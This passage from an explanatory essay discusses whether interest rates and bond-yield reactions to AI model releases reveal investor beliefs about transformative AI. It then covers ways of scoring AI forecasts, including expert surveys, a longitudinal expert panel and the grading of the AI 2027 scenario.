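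Low rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they don't show that investors dismiss it. Suppose impatience is 1 percent, γ is 1 and consumption normally grows by 2 percent a year. The 30-year real rate is then 3 percent. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 15 percent after ten years, the rate would be 11.7 percent. But if investors gave that jump a 10 percent chance, the rate would be only about 3.3 percent. The effect is small because a bond's payout is worth much more to investors if growth stays normal and they are less rich, so the bond's price mostly reflects that case.

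It is also disputed whether transformative AI would raise or lower interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) models an economy in which AI automates most human labour and raises growth from 2 to 11 percent, yet the return on safe assets falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. If that model is right, low bond yields are compatible with rapid transformation, and researchers would have to look at share prices too.

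Bond yields around release dates could provide a sharper test, since they show how markets respond to news about AI. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reports a study that found long-term bond yields typically fell after major releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this would mean investors had lowered their expectations of growth or come to see extreme outcomes as less likely. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases, so the combined effect may be smaller than the earlier result suggested. Many other things move bond yields over several weeks, and there have been few major releases to average over.

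Even if interest rates reliably reflected investors' beliefs, they would not distinguish between the main rival models. Consumption would grow slowly, keeping interest rates low, if AI stopped improving or if it kept improving but hospitals and law firms took decades to use it.

### Scoring the forecasters

Forecasting the arrival of powerful AI is hard to improve because few of the important forecasts can be checked yet. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to use, the median was 2116. Neither forecast can be checked for decades. A question's wording can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, and the first median had moved by 13 years since a survey a year earlier, so the 69-year gap may not mean that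 researchers expect very slow adoption.

Forecasts for the next few years can be scored much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks experts about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Scoring each topic separately would be more useful than giving one overall score. If experts underestimated test results but overestimated use at work, that would favour models in which absorption is the limit. If they underestimated both by similar amounts, faster improvement in capabilities might be driving faster use.

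A few dozen successful forecasts can be weaker evidence than they seem. Twenty questions about AI use in 2027 might all depend on whether one popular product does well, so someone who guessed that correctly could get most of them right. Forecasts also need to beat a simple baseline, such as an extension of last year's trend.

The AI Futures Project has graded the predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* against what has happened. Grading a scenario is harder than scoring probabilities, because a scenario describes one path in detail and its authors don't expect every detail to come true. One solution is to compare the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. If a scenario had an ability doubling every four months and it doubled every six, progress would be at two-thirds of the predicted speed. Vaguer predictions take more judgement to grade, so it would help if outsiders graded them.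 Sarma and colleagues call for independent tests of influential models for a similar reason.

*AI 2027* mainly tests the fast view of capability. It could be right about how quickly AI advances in the laboratories even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that everyone else adopts it slowly, and a single grade for the whole scenario would hide that. Forecasters could make the disagreement explicit with conditional questions, which Sarma and colleagues recommend for linking forecasts to decisions. For example, if AI systems can by 2028 complete projects that take a person several weeks, what share of work will people do with AI that year? The two camps should give very different answers, and anyone could score them if the condition came true.
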